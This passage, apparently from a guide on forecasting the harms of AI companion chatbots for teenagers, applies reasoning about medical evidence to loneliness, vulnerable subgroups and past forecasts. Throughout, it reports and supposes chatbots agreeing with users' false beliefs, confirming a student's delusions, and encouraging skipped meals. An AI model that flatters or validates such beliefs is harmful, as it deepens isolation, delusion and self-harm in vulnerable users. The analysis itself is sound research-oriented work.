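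A claim that one mechanism hid the harm from another needs separate evidence. If a trial found that the chatbot did not raise loneliness, someone might say that comfort had hidden the harm from displacement. They would then need to show that users lost company, that the chatbot comforted them, and ideally that a less comforting version made users lonelier.

### Treatments that do the opposite

A **paradoxical effect** is the opposite of the one a treatment is meant to have. Epilepsy drugs can cause seizures, for example, and antidepressants can worsen depression.

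Researchers can sometimes explain why the same drug has opposite effects. Isoprenaline may raise or lower blood pressure and may speed up or slow down the heart. Pérez-González and Iranzo quote the explanation that the drug acts on receptors in both the heart and the blood vessels, and that reflexes in the nervous system respond to changes in blood pressure. The outcome depends on the balance between these responses.

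Whether a treatment causes harm can also depend on the patient's history. *Evidence of biological mechanisms and health predictions* (Pérez-González and Rocca, 2022) describes a dengue vaccine that can provoke a deadly dengue infection in people who have never had the disease. A blood test can identify these people, but many of the countries where dengue is common can't afford to test every child.

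Howick and colleagues take paradoxical effects as a sign that mechanisms may not behave regularly. A defender of mechanistic reasoning could answer that each paradox has an undiscovered cause. Howick and colleagues reply that this assumes determinism, which needs a separate argument. The dispute matters little to an assessor, who can't predict the reversal from the known mechanism either way.

A chatbot feature might also have opposite effects on different teenagers. A message sent after a day away could please a boy whom nobody else writes to, but make a girl with a busy week feel guilty. Even a safeguard that answers every sad remark with a hotline number could lead some teenagers to stop mentioning that they are sad. These are only possibilities, but they are specific enough to ask users about.

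### Searching the chatbot

To find these mechanisms, the official can take each feature of the chatbot and ask what else it does to a user besides filling time. The official can also work backwards from loneliness, asking what else makes teenagers more or less lonely, such as sleep, confidence or a quarrel at home, and whether the chatbot affects any of these. The official should also ask how parents, friends and the company are likely to respond.

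The search should cover benefits as well as harms. Sildenafil's developers meant it to treat angina, but they discovered in the first trials that it caused erections and later sold it as Viagra.

For the companion chatbot, such a search might produce these candidates:

| Candidate | Effect on loneliness | Counterpart in feeds or television |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort after a bad day | Lowers it, if the comfort lasts | Partial: a favourite programme comforts people but can't reply |
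| Practice at conversation | Lowers it, if the skill carries over to people | None |
| Agreement with a user's false belief | Raises it, if the belief drives the user away from people | None for a belief that only this user holds |
| Memory across sessions | Could raise or lower it | None: a feed stores clicks but never mentions what a user confided |

The forecast already has a place for comfort, in its fourth step. The other three candidates are not in the forecast at all.

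A shy boy might use the chatbot to rehearse inviting a classmate to lunch. By Neugnot-Cerioli's argument about friction, this could teach him the wrong lesson, because a chatbot that always agrees never gives him the awkward reply he needs to learn to handle. Whether the rehearsal helps or harms him may depend on how the company designs the chatbot and on when researchers measure the effect. He could spend less time with other people in the first month and gain friends only after a year, in which case a six-month trial would measure only the harm.

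The chatbot could add to the harm by agreeing with users' false beliefs. For example, a girl might tell it that her classmates hate her when they don't. If the chatbot agrees, she might stop sitting with them at lunch. Unlike displacement, this doesn't require an hour of use a day, so it could make her lonely even if the first step of the official's forecast fails. Agreement could also cause harm unrelated to loneliness, for instance by confirming a boy's belief that he no longer needs his medication.

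Memory is the hardest to judge. A chatbot that remembers may make a girl feel known, and it may detect that she has been mentioning skipped meals for three weeks. But it may also carry a false belief from one conversation into the next, or make her feel that deleting the app would mean losing a friend.

A survey of the harms of feeds and television, however thorough, would not reveal possible mechanisms that have no counterpart in those media. Policies tested in one place and adopted in another can have the same problem. In a trial that Tennessee ran in 79 schools in the 1980s, pupils in small classes learned more than pupils in large ones. California then spent a billion dollars a year on reducing class sizes, with little effect on achievement. Pérez-González (2023) explains in *Evidence of mechanisms in evidence-based policy* that many Californian schools had no spare rooms, so they took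 space from music, athletics and special needs teaching. The schools in the Tennessee trial had not had to do this, so studying the trial's results more closely would not have revealed the side effect.

A mechanism that is new to media may be familiar elsewhere. Psychologists use role-play to teach social skills, and people have long had friends who agree with everything they say. An official who wants to know how constant agreement affects teenagers may learn more from research on such friendships than from research on social media feeds, though the friendship research would have to pass the same checks.

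A trial can also miss harms that it does not measure. Pérez-González gives the example of a hot-desking trial that records employees' productivity but not their anxiety. If the official's waiting-list trial used only a loneliness questionnaire, it would not detect a rise in false beliefs. The official could add a few open questions about what has changed in the teenagers' lives, and read the complaints that users and parents send to the company.

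Nobody can be sure that such a search is complete. Howick requires that researchers have no obvious gaps in their knowledge of the chain. Wilde argues that the reasoning behind hormone replacement therapy met this standard but still failed because it had gaps that were not obvious. If we also ruled out hidden gaps, almost no reasoning would pass. Even the reasoning for treating goitre with radioactive iodine, which Howick uses as an example of good reasoning, would fail, because researchers thought the treatment might make the thyroid swell and breathing worse.

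Wilde concludes that there may be no non-circular rule for telling in advance which chains to believe. The official can at least list the mechanisms they considered, so that a psychiatrist or a teenager can point out any that are missing.

### Why danger is easier to predict than safety

Pérez-González and Rocca argue that even if hidden mechanisms are always possible, whether knowledge of mechanisms can support a prediction depends on what is being predicted. They consider a doctor who knows how a drug affected the people in a study and must decide what this means for one patient. The doctor wants to know whether the drug will work, which is a question about one intended effect, and whether it is safe, which is a question about every possible unwanted effect.

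To be confident that the drug will work, the doctor needs to know that the relevant mechanisms in the patient are very similar to those in the study. Pérez-González and Rocca describe four obstacles:

- There is no reliable procedure for measuring how similar two mechanisms are.
- Doctors usually know only fragments of the mechanisms.
- Unknown mechanisms in the patient may mask the effect.
- The same mechanism may behave differently in a different person.

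These obstacles matter less for some treatments. Inhaled anaesthetics act on ion channels in nerve cells, which work much the same way in most animals. A doctor can therefore expect an anaesthetic to work to some extent on an obese patient with diabetes, even if the trials included nobody like her. But fat absorbs the gas and releases it slowly, so the doctor can't predict how long she will stay unconscious from knowledge of ion channels alone.

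Predicting that a drug will not work requires much less knowledge than predicting that it will. Doctors use botulinum toxin to relax muscles, and some long-term patients develop antibodies that neutralise it. A doctor who finds these antibodies can expect the treatment to weaken or fail, even without knowing much else about the patient. The treatment would keep its full effect only if other mechanisms exactly compensated for the antibodies, which Pérez-González and Rocca consider highly unlikely.

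Showing that something is safe takes more knowledge than finding good reason to call it unsafe. A doctor who learns that a patient is allergic to an ingredient in a drug has good reason to call the drug unsafe for that patient. Unknown mechanisms might change the reaction, but they are unlikely to prevent all harm. To show that the drug is safe, the doctor would have to rule out every mechanism by which it could harm the patient, including undiscovered ones.

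Warfarin shows how hard it is to find every mechanism that changes a drug's effects. It prevents blood clots, but too much of it can cause fatal bleeding, and many foods and other drugs affect how much the body absorbs. A doctor can make sure that a patient avoids all the known interactions and still miss an unknown one. Researchers discovered only in 1989, by chance, that grapefruit juice interferes with many drugs, including warfarin. The epilepsy drug valproic acid went on sale in the 1970s, but until 2010 doctors could not predict which children would suffer a rare, fatal liver reaction to it. Researchers later linked the reaction to a mutation in one protein.

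The argument gives four combinations:

| Question | Evidence of mechanisms that points to "yes" | Evidence of mechanisms that points to "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Will the drug work for this patient? | Weaker: all the relevant mechanisms must be similar (an anaesthetic for an obese patient) | Stronger: one relevant difference is enough (antibodies against botulinum toxin) |
| Will the drug harm this patient in some way? | Stronger: one harmful mechanism is enough (an allergy to an ingredient) | Weaker: every harmful mechanism must be absent (warfarin) |

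The antiviral drug abacavir can cause a life-threatening allergic reaction in patients with a certain variant of a gene for an immune protein. Doctors can test for the variant before prescribing it. Abacavir does not fit neatly into the table, because the question is about one particular harm.

The doctor can be confident that a patient without the variant won't have this reaction, because an essential part of the mechanism is missing. It is less certain that a patient with the variant will react, because something else may prevent the reaction. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 patients have the variant, that half of these would react, and that nobody else would. A negative test then lowers the risk of a reaction from 3% to zero, while a positive test raises it only to 50%.

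Pérez-González and Rocca give two reasons why the doctor will still avoid abacavir after a positive test. First, better evidence about side effects is often missing, because researchers can't ethically run a trial to see whether a drug hurts people. Second, a potentially fatal reaction is worth avoiding even if it is uncertain. These are good reasons to choose another drug, but they do not raise the 50%.

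The official is predicting a particular harm, a 3-point rise in loneliness, so the forecast is difficult for the same reasons as a prediction that a drug will work. The official can't make it more credible by pointing out that danger is easier to predict than safety.

### How likely is exact cancellation?

Pérez-González and Rocca's argument depends on the claim that mechanisms rarely cancel exactly. But Andersen (2013) argues in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* that in complex evolved systems, mechanisms that maintain an equilibrium are highly likely to cancel effects. For example, someone who walks into a cold room loses heat faster, but shivering and narrower blood vessels keep their body temperature almost constant. An observer who looked only at their temperature might conclude that the cold had no effect.

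Loneliness may partly correct itself, since a lonely teenager has a reason to ring a friend. But it is unlikely to be as well regulated as body temperature, because then few people would stay lonely for years.

A mechanism can also prevent a harm by more than offsetting it. If the chatbot's comfort lowers loneliness by 6 points and displacement raises it by 4, loneliness falls by 2 points overall, and a forecast that it would rise would be wrong.

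The argument is more convincing when the question is whether a drug will do harm of any kind. A mechanism that prevents one harm often leaves others in place and may cause new ones.

### Two ways to be negative

Jerkert (2015), in *Philosophical Issues in Medical Intervention Research*, observes that writing on evidence-based medicine has focused on positive mechanistic reasoning, which claims that a chain of mechanisms exists and benefits the patient. Negative mechanistic reasoning claims either that a chain exists but leads to harm, or that no chain exists.

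Jerkert distinguishes three main types of negative mechanistic reasoning. One type is negative only because the predicted effect is harmful, and its positive counterpart is reasoning to a beneficial effect. The other two are arguments that the proposed causal chain does not hold, and they have no positive counterpart of much interest as evidence. Each type can be strong or weak, but Jerkert argues that they differ in how strong they typically are.

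The distinction helps to explain why two of the four combinations in the table are stronger. To predict that a drug won't work, a doctor needs to find only one broken link in the causal chain. A prediction that a drug is unsafe needs every link to hold, as a prediction of benefit does. It is easier to support than a prediction of benefit only because any harm counts, so the doctor can choose whichever chain is best established.

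Arguments about the companion chatbot include predictions that it will cause a harm and predictions that it won't. "It will make teenagers lonelier by taking them away from their friends" depends on a chain of five steps. "It won't make girls compare themselves with their classmates' photographs, because it doesn't show them any" is much easier to defend, since it only requires the first step of a chain to fail.

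### From one patient to a new product

In Pérez-González and Rocca's argument, the drug has already harmed people in a study, and the doctor only has to find out whether the same mechanism is present in the patient. The official has no such study of the chatbot. Feeds may have harmed teenagers, but the chatbot is a different product, so the official is more like a doctor offered a new drug that resembles a dangerous one. The official must first show that the chatbot has the harmful mechanism. Until then, the argument gives little support to a prediction of harm.

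That changes once investigators understand how the chatbot itself has harmed someone. Suppose they establish that a boy with psychosis stopped taking his medication because the chatbot agreed with him. The official would then have good reason to expect the same danger to other users with psychosis, and from the next version if it agrees as readily.

The argument that a difference breaks the causal chain is easier to apply to new products, as with the missing photographs. But Pérez-González and Iranzo caution that although a relevant difference between two cases makes it unjustified to extrapolate from one to the other, it does not prove that the effect is absent from the second. The chatbot might make girls unhappy with their looks in some other way that the research on photographs would not cover.

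The warning about safety also applies here, even more strongly. If the company's chatbot had no likes, public profiles or endless scroll, that would rule out some of the harms known from feeds. It would not rule out harm from the chatbot's memory or its agreement with users, so the company could not cite those missing features as proof of safety. Similarly, a list of known drug interactions could not protect patients from grapefruit juice before 1989.

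The number of people also matters, because the doctor asks about one patient and the official asks about two million users. If the chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000, the expected number of victims is 20, and the chance that there are none is about one in 500 million, assuming the cases are independent. With so many users, whether anyone is harmed depends almost entirely on whether the chatbot has any harmful mechanism at all.

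### Three claims about harm

A forecast of harm may therefore make one of three claims, which need very different evidence:

| Claim | What it requires | For the companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Some harm will occur | A harmful mechanism that operates in at least a few users and that nothing fully offsets in all of them | Some teenager will follow dangerous advice that the chatbot gives |
| This harm will occur | The net effect of all routes to the named harm, for a stated population, period and comparison | Users will be at least 3 points lonelier after six months than teenagers on the waiting list |
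| Harm will exceed benefit | The net effects on everything that matters, how many people each one affects, and a judgement about how to weigh them | Teenagers as a group would be better off without the chatbot |

The second and third claims each imply the first, so neither can be more probable than the first. But the second and third don't imply each other. The chatbot could make teenagers lonelier on average and still do more good than harm if it persuaded enough suicidal users to seek help. It could also leave average loneliness unchanged but do more harm than good by strengthening false beliefs.

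The first claim is the easiest to support but the least informative. School football injures some teenagers, but few people would ban it for that reason alone. The claim is more useful when it names a mechanism the company could remove at little cost, such as replies that encourage a user to stop eating.

For the second claim, the official needs to know what masks the harm and what adds to it. Knowing the mechanisms can suggest where to look, but it rarely gives the sizes of opposing effects. A trial that compares users with people on the waiting list measures the sum of these effects directly, even if nobody has identified all of them. This is a large advantage over reasoning step by step, and one reason to collect outcome data even when the mechanisms seem clear.

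A trial alone can't settle the third claim. Suppose the chatbot makes 100,000 isolated teenagers noticeably less lonely and leads 50 others to hurt themselves. No mechanism or measurement determines how many teenagers would have to become less lonely to make up for one who is injured, so two officials who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether the chatbot does more harm than good.

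Assessors often move between these claims without saying so. Common Sense Media's testers saw AI companions give dangerous replies, which is strong evidence that some teenagers will be harmed. Its recommendation that nobody under 18 should use such products goes further, because it also covers teenagers whom a companion might help. The recommendation could still be right if the harms outweigh the benefits, but showing this requires evidence about benefits that the tests did not collect. It could also be right because some risks to children are unacceptable whatever the benefits, but that is a moral judgement that needs its own defence.

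## Estimate the size of the harm and who bears it

Even if the official could show that the chatbot makes some teenagers lonelier, they wouldn't know which teenagers or by how much. The same mechanism can have a large effect on one group of people and almost none on another.

### What a cause needs in order to work

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright illustrates this point with nutrition programmes that worked in Tamil Nadu but not in Bangladesh. The Indian programme succeeded twice, and in its second phase severe malnutrition fell by 44% over five years. Children's bodies presumably use food in much the same way in both places, so something else must explain the different results.

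Cartwright calls the missing condition a **support factor**, meaning one that must be present for a cause to produce its effect. Extra food and good advice help a child only if the person who receives them decides what the child eats. The project in Bangladesh addressed mothers, but men do the shopping in rural areas there, and a wife who lives with her mother-in-law usually has to defer to her about the household. Howick and colleagues call these the "man shopper" and "mother-in-law" factors.

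They object that this explanation came after the project had failed. It might have helped planners fix the project, but it might also have led them to do harm. Suppose consultants had identified both factors and advised delivering food straight to the mothers, out of reach of everyone else. Husbands and mothers-in-law might have resented this and become abusive. To foresee that, the consultants would have had to know every mechanism the new plan would set off, and with that knowledge they would hardly have needed the evidence from Tamil Nadu.

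The objection is partly fair, because once a project has failed in one of two places, anyone can find some difference between them. But before a project starts, we can already ask who buys the food in a village and who shares it out. Support factors are more useful when we ask about them in advance than when we use them to explain a failure.

The chatbot can make a teenager lonelier by displacement only if she uses it when she would otherwise be with friends. Displacement may therefore do most harm to sociable teenagers, although assessors usually worry more about lonely ones. Lonely teenagers may be in more danger when the chatbot agrees with their false beliefs, because they have fewer people to contradict it. So the official needs to specify the mechanism before deciding who is vulnerable to it.

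### Carrying an effect to new users

An average can hide such differences. Howick and colleagues describe a European trial of surgery to clear a narrowed artery in the neck and so prevent strokes. The operation appeared to increase mortality by about 0.5%, but a later analysis of only the patients with severely narrowed arteries found a benefit. A hospital that treats mostly severe cases would be wrong to rely on the trial's average.

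Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a formula for correcting an average when the mix of people changes. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure the effect of some exposure in each age group. They want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can take the result for each age group in Los Angeles, multiply it by that group's share of New York's population, and add up the products:

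$$P^*(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

Here *x* is the exposure, *y* the outcome and *z* the age group. do(*x*) means that someone sets the exposure, as in a trial, instead of people choosing it. *P* refers to Los Angeles and *P*\* to New York. The same weighting works for an average change in well-being.

Suppose a product lowers well-being by 0.30 standard deviations among vulnerable users and by 0.02 among everyone else. If 20% of users are vulnerable, the average loss is 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.02, or 0.076. If 50% are vulnerable, it is 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.02, or 0.16. The average more than doubles, although the effect on each group stays the same.

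A forecast based on social media feeds depends on whether the new product attracts a similar mix of users. Nearly all teenagers use social media, so its users are roughly a cross-section of teenagers, but a companion chatbot may attract mainly those who want company. Vulnerable users bear 79% of the total loss when they are a fifth of users, and 94% when they are half.

### Where the formula fails

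The calculation assumes that the effect within each group carries over. Pearl and Bareinboim give an example in which this assumption fails. Suppose that people's response to the exposure depends on their age, but researchers in Los Angeles and New York didn't record age, so they group people by how well they speak the language. If New Yorkers learn the language earlier in life, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same skill will tend to differ in age, and so will respond differently. If the two cities have the same mix of ages, the overall result from Los Angeles applies to New York unchanged, and weighting it by skill would introduce an error. Researchers can't tell this from the skill scores alone, because they also need to know why the scores differ between the cities.

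A score on a loneliness questionnaire could mislead the official in the same way. The high scorers on a feed may be mostly teenagers whose classmates exclude them, while those using the chatbot may be mostly teenagers who have just moved to a new town and will make friends by spring. Even if their scores are the same, there is little reason to expect the chatbot to affect the second group as the feed affects the first.

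The formula also fails if the exposure changes which group people belong to. If the official groups current users by how lonely they are today, some may be in the lonely group because of the chatbot. The official should group them by how lonely they said they were when they signed up.

Pearl and Bareinboim's formula carries the effect of one exposure from one population to another, but predicting a new product's harms from a known mechanism changes the exposure as well. They represent two settings in a single diagram and mark each mechanism that might differ between them. The formula works only if the mechanism that produces the outcome within each group is unmarked, meaning it is assumed to be the same in both settings. That assumption is in doubt when the settings are a feed and a chatbot. Comparative process tracing could reduce the doubt for some stages of the mechanism, but a loss of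 0.30 among vulnerable users of feeds is still not an estimate of the loss among vulnerable users of a chatbot.

The formula is more useful once someone has run a trial of the chatbot itself. If the waiting-list trial measures the effect separately for lonely teenagers and other teenagers, the official can estimate the average effect on next year's users, or on users in another country, by finding out what share of them are lonely.

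Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers would rather list the threats to extrapolation than state the assumptions that would justify it. Listing threats looks prudent, but the criticism that an explicit assumption invites is useful to an official. The official should therefore write the assumption beside the number, for example, "this figure is correct if lonely teenagers respond to the chatbot as they do to feeds".

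### How much people differ

The psychologists Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter proposed the differential susceptibility to media effects model, which attributes variation in media effects to a person's disposition, stage of development and social surroundings. Some of these factors are stable, such as a tendency to compare oneself with others, while others change within weeks, as Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues explain in *Changing or stable?* (2024). A teenager might enjoy social media while she is in love and find it painful after the break-up.

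*The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues, 2020) followed 63 Dutch teenagers aged 14 and 15, who reported up to six times a day for a week how happy they felt and whether they had been using social media. On average, use made no difference. But after browsing without posting or sending messages, 46% tended to feel better, 10% worse, and 44% about the same. Each teenager answered at most 42 times, so the individual results are rough, but the teenagers differed more than chance alone would easily explain.

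A longer study, *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025), found much more harm. It used 44,211 diary entries collected from 479 Dutch teenagers over 100 days in 2023. On days when they spent more time on social media, 64% of the teenagers tended to be less happy and 11% tended to be happier. About 60% had wholly or mostly negative results across happiness, self-esteem and closeness to friends.

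The two studies' findings are closer than the figures of 10% and 64% make them appear. The later study counted any correlation stronger than 0.05 as an effect, while the earlier one required 0.10. It also examined whole days instead of the previous hour, and it included TikTok. Neither study can fully separate cause from effect. Van der Wal and colleagues controlled for each teenager's mood on the previous day, but a teenager who quarrels with a friend at lunch may be unhappy that evening and scroll more because of it.

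Their results differed in direction between platforms, which makes it hard to apply an estimate from one product to another. On days when teenagers spent more time on YouTube or TikTok, they felt less close to their friends (−0.11 and −0.09). On days when they spent more time on Snapchat or WhatsApp, they felt closer (0.09 and 0.17). A companion chatbot resembles WhatsApp because it is a private conversation, but it also resembles YouTube because there is no friend at the other end. Because the direction of the effect depends on the app, we can't estimate the size of a chatbot's effect from research on social media in general.

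To use the formula, the official also needs groups that someone can identify in advance. Van der Wal and colleagues compared groups of teenagers with different patterns of effects by gender, age and how clear a sense they had of who they were. The groups did not differ reliably in any of these, partly because some were small.

Depression looks like a more promising way to identify vulnerable users. In *A harsher reality for adolescents with depression on social media*, Janssen, Valkenburg and colleagues (2025) followed 479 teenagers for 100 days, 16.9% of whom were clinically depressed. The depressed teenagers posted as often as the others and scrolled for as long, so records of time spent would not have identified them. But they had worse experiences and reported feeling twice as insecure.

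Vulnerability may also be temporary. Pouwels and colleagues studied 297 teenagers for three weeks in late 2019 and again for three weeks in June 2020. How social media affected a teenager in the first period only weakly predicted how it affected the same teenager in the second, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.25. The true stability is probably higher, because the first Covid lockdown came between the two periods and rough measurements make any correlation look weaker. Still, the result is a reason not to treat vulnerable teenagers as a fixed group. If 20% are vulnerable in any given half-year and vulnerability in the two halves is unrelated, 36% will be vulnerable at some point in the year.

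Evidence on chatbots also suggests that averages hide differences between users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which using a chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. But users who wanted to connect with someone treated the chatbot as more human, and users who treated it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with people. A follow-up four weeks later found that word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

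Li and colleagues warn that the average result of such a trial can hide a harmed subgroup, but that poorly designed subgroup analyses produce unreliable findings. A researcher who divides users in twenty ways will probably find some group that looks worse off by chance. The official should therefore name the groups before the trial begins. The mechanisms suggest three: teenagers with few friends, teenagers with many, and teenagers who are depressed.

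### Who uses chatbots, and how heavily

The last number needed is the share of users in each group. Surveys differ widely on how many young people turn to chatbots for company or comfort.

A Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025, reported in *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), found that 12% of American teenagers had got emotional support from chatbots and 16% had used them for casual conversation. *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (Gotkine, June 2026) reported that almost one in five adolescents used them for advice on mental health. *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (Jed Foundation, October 2026) reported that more than half of middle and high school students use AI when they feel sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed.

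Use may have grown during that year, but the questions also differ. A boy who asks ChatGPT to explain a chemistry problem while stressed about a test might count in the last survey but not in the first. None of these figures is the share of users who are vulnerable, but an assessor who used one of them as a stand-in could choose anything from 12% to over 50%. With the effects in the earlier illustration, the average loss would then range from 0.05 to at least 0.16.

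These surveys also mainly cover general-purpose chatbots, whose users may be quite different from those of dedicated companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a sample of users in which 90% were lonely, a much higher share than among comparable students. Neugnot-Cerioli cites research in which teenagers with more stress and worse relationships were more strongly drawn to chatbots that behaved like a friend. In a British survey she describes, 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting to a chatbot felt like talking to a friend, as did 50% of those with special educational needs or a condition that required professional help.

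NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that, in the Jed Foundation's survey of 5,500 students, young people in distress who use AI were more likely to report poor mental health and past suicidal thoughts. Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, told NPR that the data can't show whether AI contributes to the distress or distressed students turn to AI. The psychologist Anne Maheux said that preliminary data from other researchers suggest both. For the official, either explanation means that a chatbot used for comfort will have more vulnerable users than a feed.

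The best recent figures on how much young people use chatbots come from a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), Common Sense Media reports that 47% of teenagers use AI at least weekly in their free time. Those who used it the day before the survey spent about an hour on it. Only 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed it a lot. When asked which platform they couldn't live without, 4% of the young people surveyed named ChatGPT, while 32% of teenagers named YouTube.

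The first step of the official's forecast holds only if users average an hour a day over six months, counting days when they don't open the app. That would be unusually heavy use for a chatbot, though a companion app that messages users who stay away might reach that average.

Average use also hides differences between users. Studies suggest that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use of AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Suppose the 20% of users who are vulnerable talk to a chatbot for two hours a day and the other 80% for half an hour. The vulnerable users would then account for half of all hours, so a company that chose features to increase total hours would be tuning its product largely to them.

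### Rare harms among 1.2 billion people

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. A harm that affects one in 10,000 of them would affect 120,000 people. If each of those people lost two standard deviations of well-being, the average across all users would fall by only 0.0002 standard deviations. The average can therefore look reassuring while many people are seriously harmed, and even large trials may not detect the harm.

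A small share of users can be a large number of people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs consistent with an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. Those figures imply about 700 million weekly users. If the share has stayed the same, the number of people would now be 840,000, which implies 1.2 billion weekly users.

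The figure counts people who show signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT, many of whom would have been ill without it. The report says only that chatbots might amplify delusions in people who are already vulnerable. The figure shows how many people such an effect could reach but doesn't measure how many it has harmed.

Counting tragedies among users has the same limitation. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 of these users, or 120,000 people, would die by suicide in a year if ChatGPT did not exist. With ChatGPT available, some of them would talk to it shortly before they died. If it changed the risk by 1%, there would be 1,200 more or 1,200 fewer deaths a year, depending on the direction of the change. News reports of individual cases would look much the same either way. With this many users, even a very small effect is worth knowing about, but the number of users is not evidence of whether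 the effect is good or bad.

The official should also count only the people the mechanism can reach. If a harm depends on treating a chatbot as a friend, and one user in 20 does so, 60 million of the 1.2 billion users are exposed to it. Among American adults, 4% have used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). About one in five adults under 30 have used them for emotional support or advice.

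### A direction, a range or no figure

An official under pressure to be specific may use an effect size from research on feeds in a chatbot forecast. The number would look like a measurement of the chatbot, and readers would soon forget that it came from research on feeds.

If the chatbot has the mechanism and the official has good reason to think that nothing outweighs it, but nobody has measured this product's effect, the forecast should give only the direction of the effect. Research on the older medium can support the claim that a product will reduce time with friends without supporting an estimate of how many hours.

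To estimate a range, an official needs measurements from the product itself, or from a very similar version, and some knowledge of who the users are. Suppose early trials put the loss of well-being between 0.10 and 0.30 standard deviations for vulnerable users and between 0 and 0.02 for others, and that between 20% and 50% of users are vulnerable. The average loss across all users is then between 0.02 and 0.16 standard deviations. The highest figure is eight times the lowest, but reporting only a figure from the middle would hide how uncertain the estimate is.

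If the early trials can't rule out that the chatbot's comfort improves vulnerable users' well-being by 0.10, the estimated average effect ranges from a gain of 0.05 to a loss of 0.16. The official should then forecast neither the size nor the direction of the effect, but can still say which groups to study and why.

This last case applies to the loneliness forecast for teenagers with few friends, because the chatbot might comfort them more than it harms them. The official has somewhat better grounds for predicting a direction for teenagers who see their friends often, since they have more time with friends to lose and less need of a substitute. The 3 points are still a useful threshold for the waiting-list trial to test, but they are not an estimate of what will happen.

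A range is easier to justify for dangerous advice. Suppose the company's records show that one in 1,000 of its two million users mentions skipping meals in a given month, and testers find that the chatbot encourages this in 2% to 10% of such conversations. The official can forecast that between 40 and 200 teenagers a month will receive encouragement to skip meals. The forecast should not estimate how many of them will eat less as a result until someone has evidence on that.

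## Compare earlier forecasts with what happened

Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people have predicted many harms from generative AI, often based on mechanisms known from older media. Researchers now have data on some of those harms. How those predictions turned out should affect how much the official trusts the forecast about loneliness.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so an assessor should ask four questions about it:

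- Did the harm occur?
- Did it come about by the mechanism the forecaster named?
- Was it as large as the forecaster expected?
- Did it affect the people the forecaster expected?

Assessors can easily skip the second question, whether the predicted mechanism caused the harm. Suppose the chatbot does make its teenage users 3 points lonelier, but only because it keeps them up late. The forecast would look like a success, even though losing time with friends didn't cause the loneliness. A rule that protected time with friends would not help these teenagers, and an assessor who counted the case as evidence for displacement would probably make a worse forecast next time.

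The choice of cases can also distort the result, because people remember the forecasts that came true. Suppose that 20 of 100 forecasts come true, and that journalists return to 90% of the successes but only 10% of the failures. Their readers would hear about 18 successes and 8 failures, and might conclude that forecasters are right 69% of the time.

In August 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial warning that chatbots could feed delusions. Dolan (2025) reports in *ChatGPT psychosis?* that it had roughly 100 views a month until news of such cases spread, and then more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. If no cases had appeared, hardly anyone would have had a reason to look up the editorial.

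An assessor should therefore choose cases by a rule that ignores whether the forecast came true. The rule used here requires that someone stated the forecast publicly before most of the outcome data existed, that the forecast named a way in which AI would cause the harm, and that researchers later measured something relevant to the forecast. Four forecasts that meet these conditions concern delusions, elections, tailored persuasion and loneliness. They are still not a random sample, because researchers follow up prominent forecasts more than obscure ones, and anyone who applies the rule in 2026 already knows some of the outcomes.

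### Chatbots and delusions

A delusion is a false belief that resists evidence, and it is a common symptom of psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality. Østergaard asked in an editorial whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to Dolan, he argued that talking to something that seems alive, while knowing it is a machine, could trigger psychosis in such people, especially if the chatbot confirmed far-fetched ideas. *The Parallel Consultation* describes his hypothesis slightly differently, attributing the danger to how realistic the conversations are and how little most people understand about the technology, which leaves room for paranoia.

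At the time there were no verified cases, so Østergaard made up examples. One imaginary patient believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot, and another that she had devised a plan to save the planet.

*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* recounts that people with psychosis have built the technology of their day into their delusions for over a century, and that in recent decades some have believed websites or satellites were manipulating them. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* describes patients who thought radio or television was sending them personal messages. These are weak precedents for the forecast, because the technology may have supplied only the topic of the delusion for people who would have become ill anyway.

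In his editorial, Østergaard, a psychiatrist, mentioned a closer precedent, earlier accounts of people who developed delusions while chatting with other people online. He conceded that causation was difficult to establish in those cases, but argued that the risk with chatbots was higher. His forecast rested partly on those few cases and largely on his own use of chatbots. He told Aarhus University, in *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, that he had a "gut feeling" about the danger after experimenting with them.

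Psychiatrists have since described real patients, including a Danish student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. Over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, he came to believe that he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs. In his chat log, ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed these beliefs. He was also finishing his thesis while several relatives were seriously ill, so the chatbot was not the only strain on him. In another case, reported in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several factors that influenced how the patient behaved and deteriorated, but not the primary cause.

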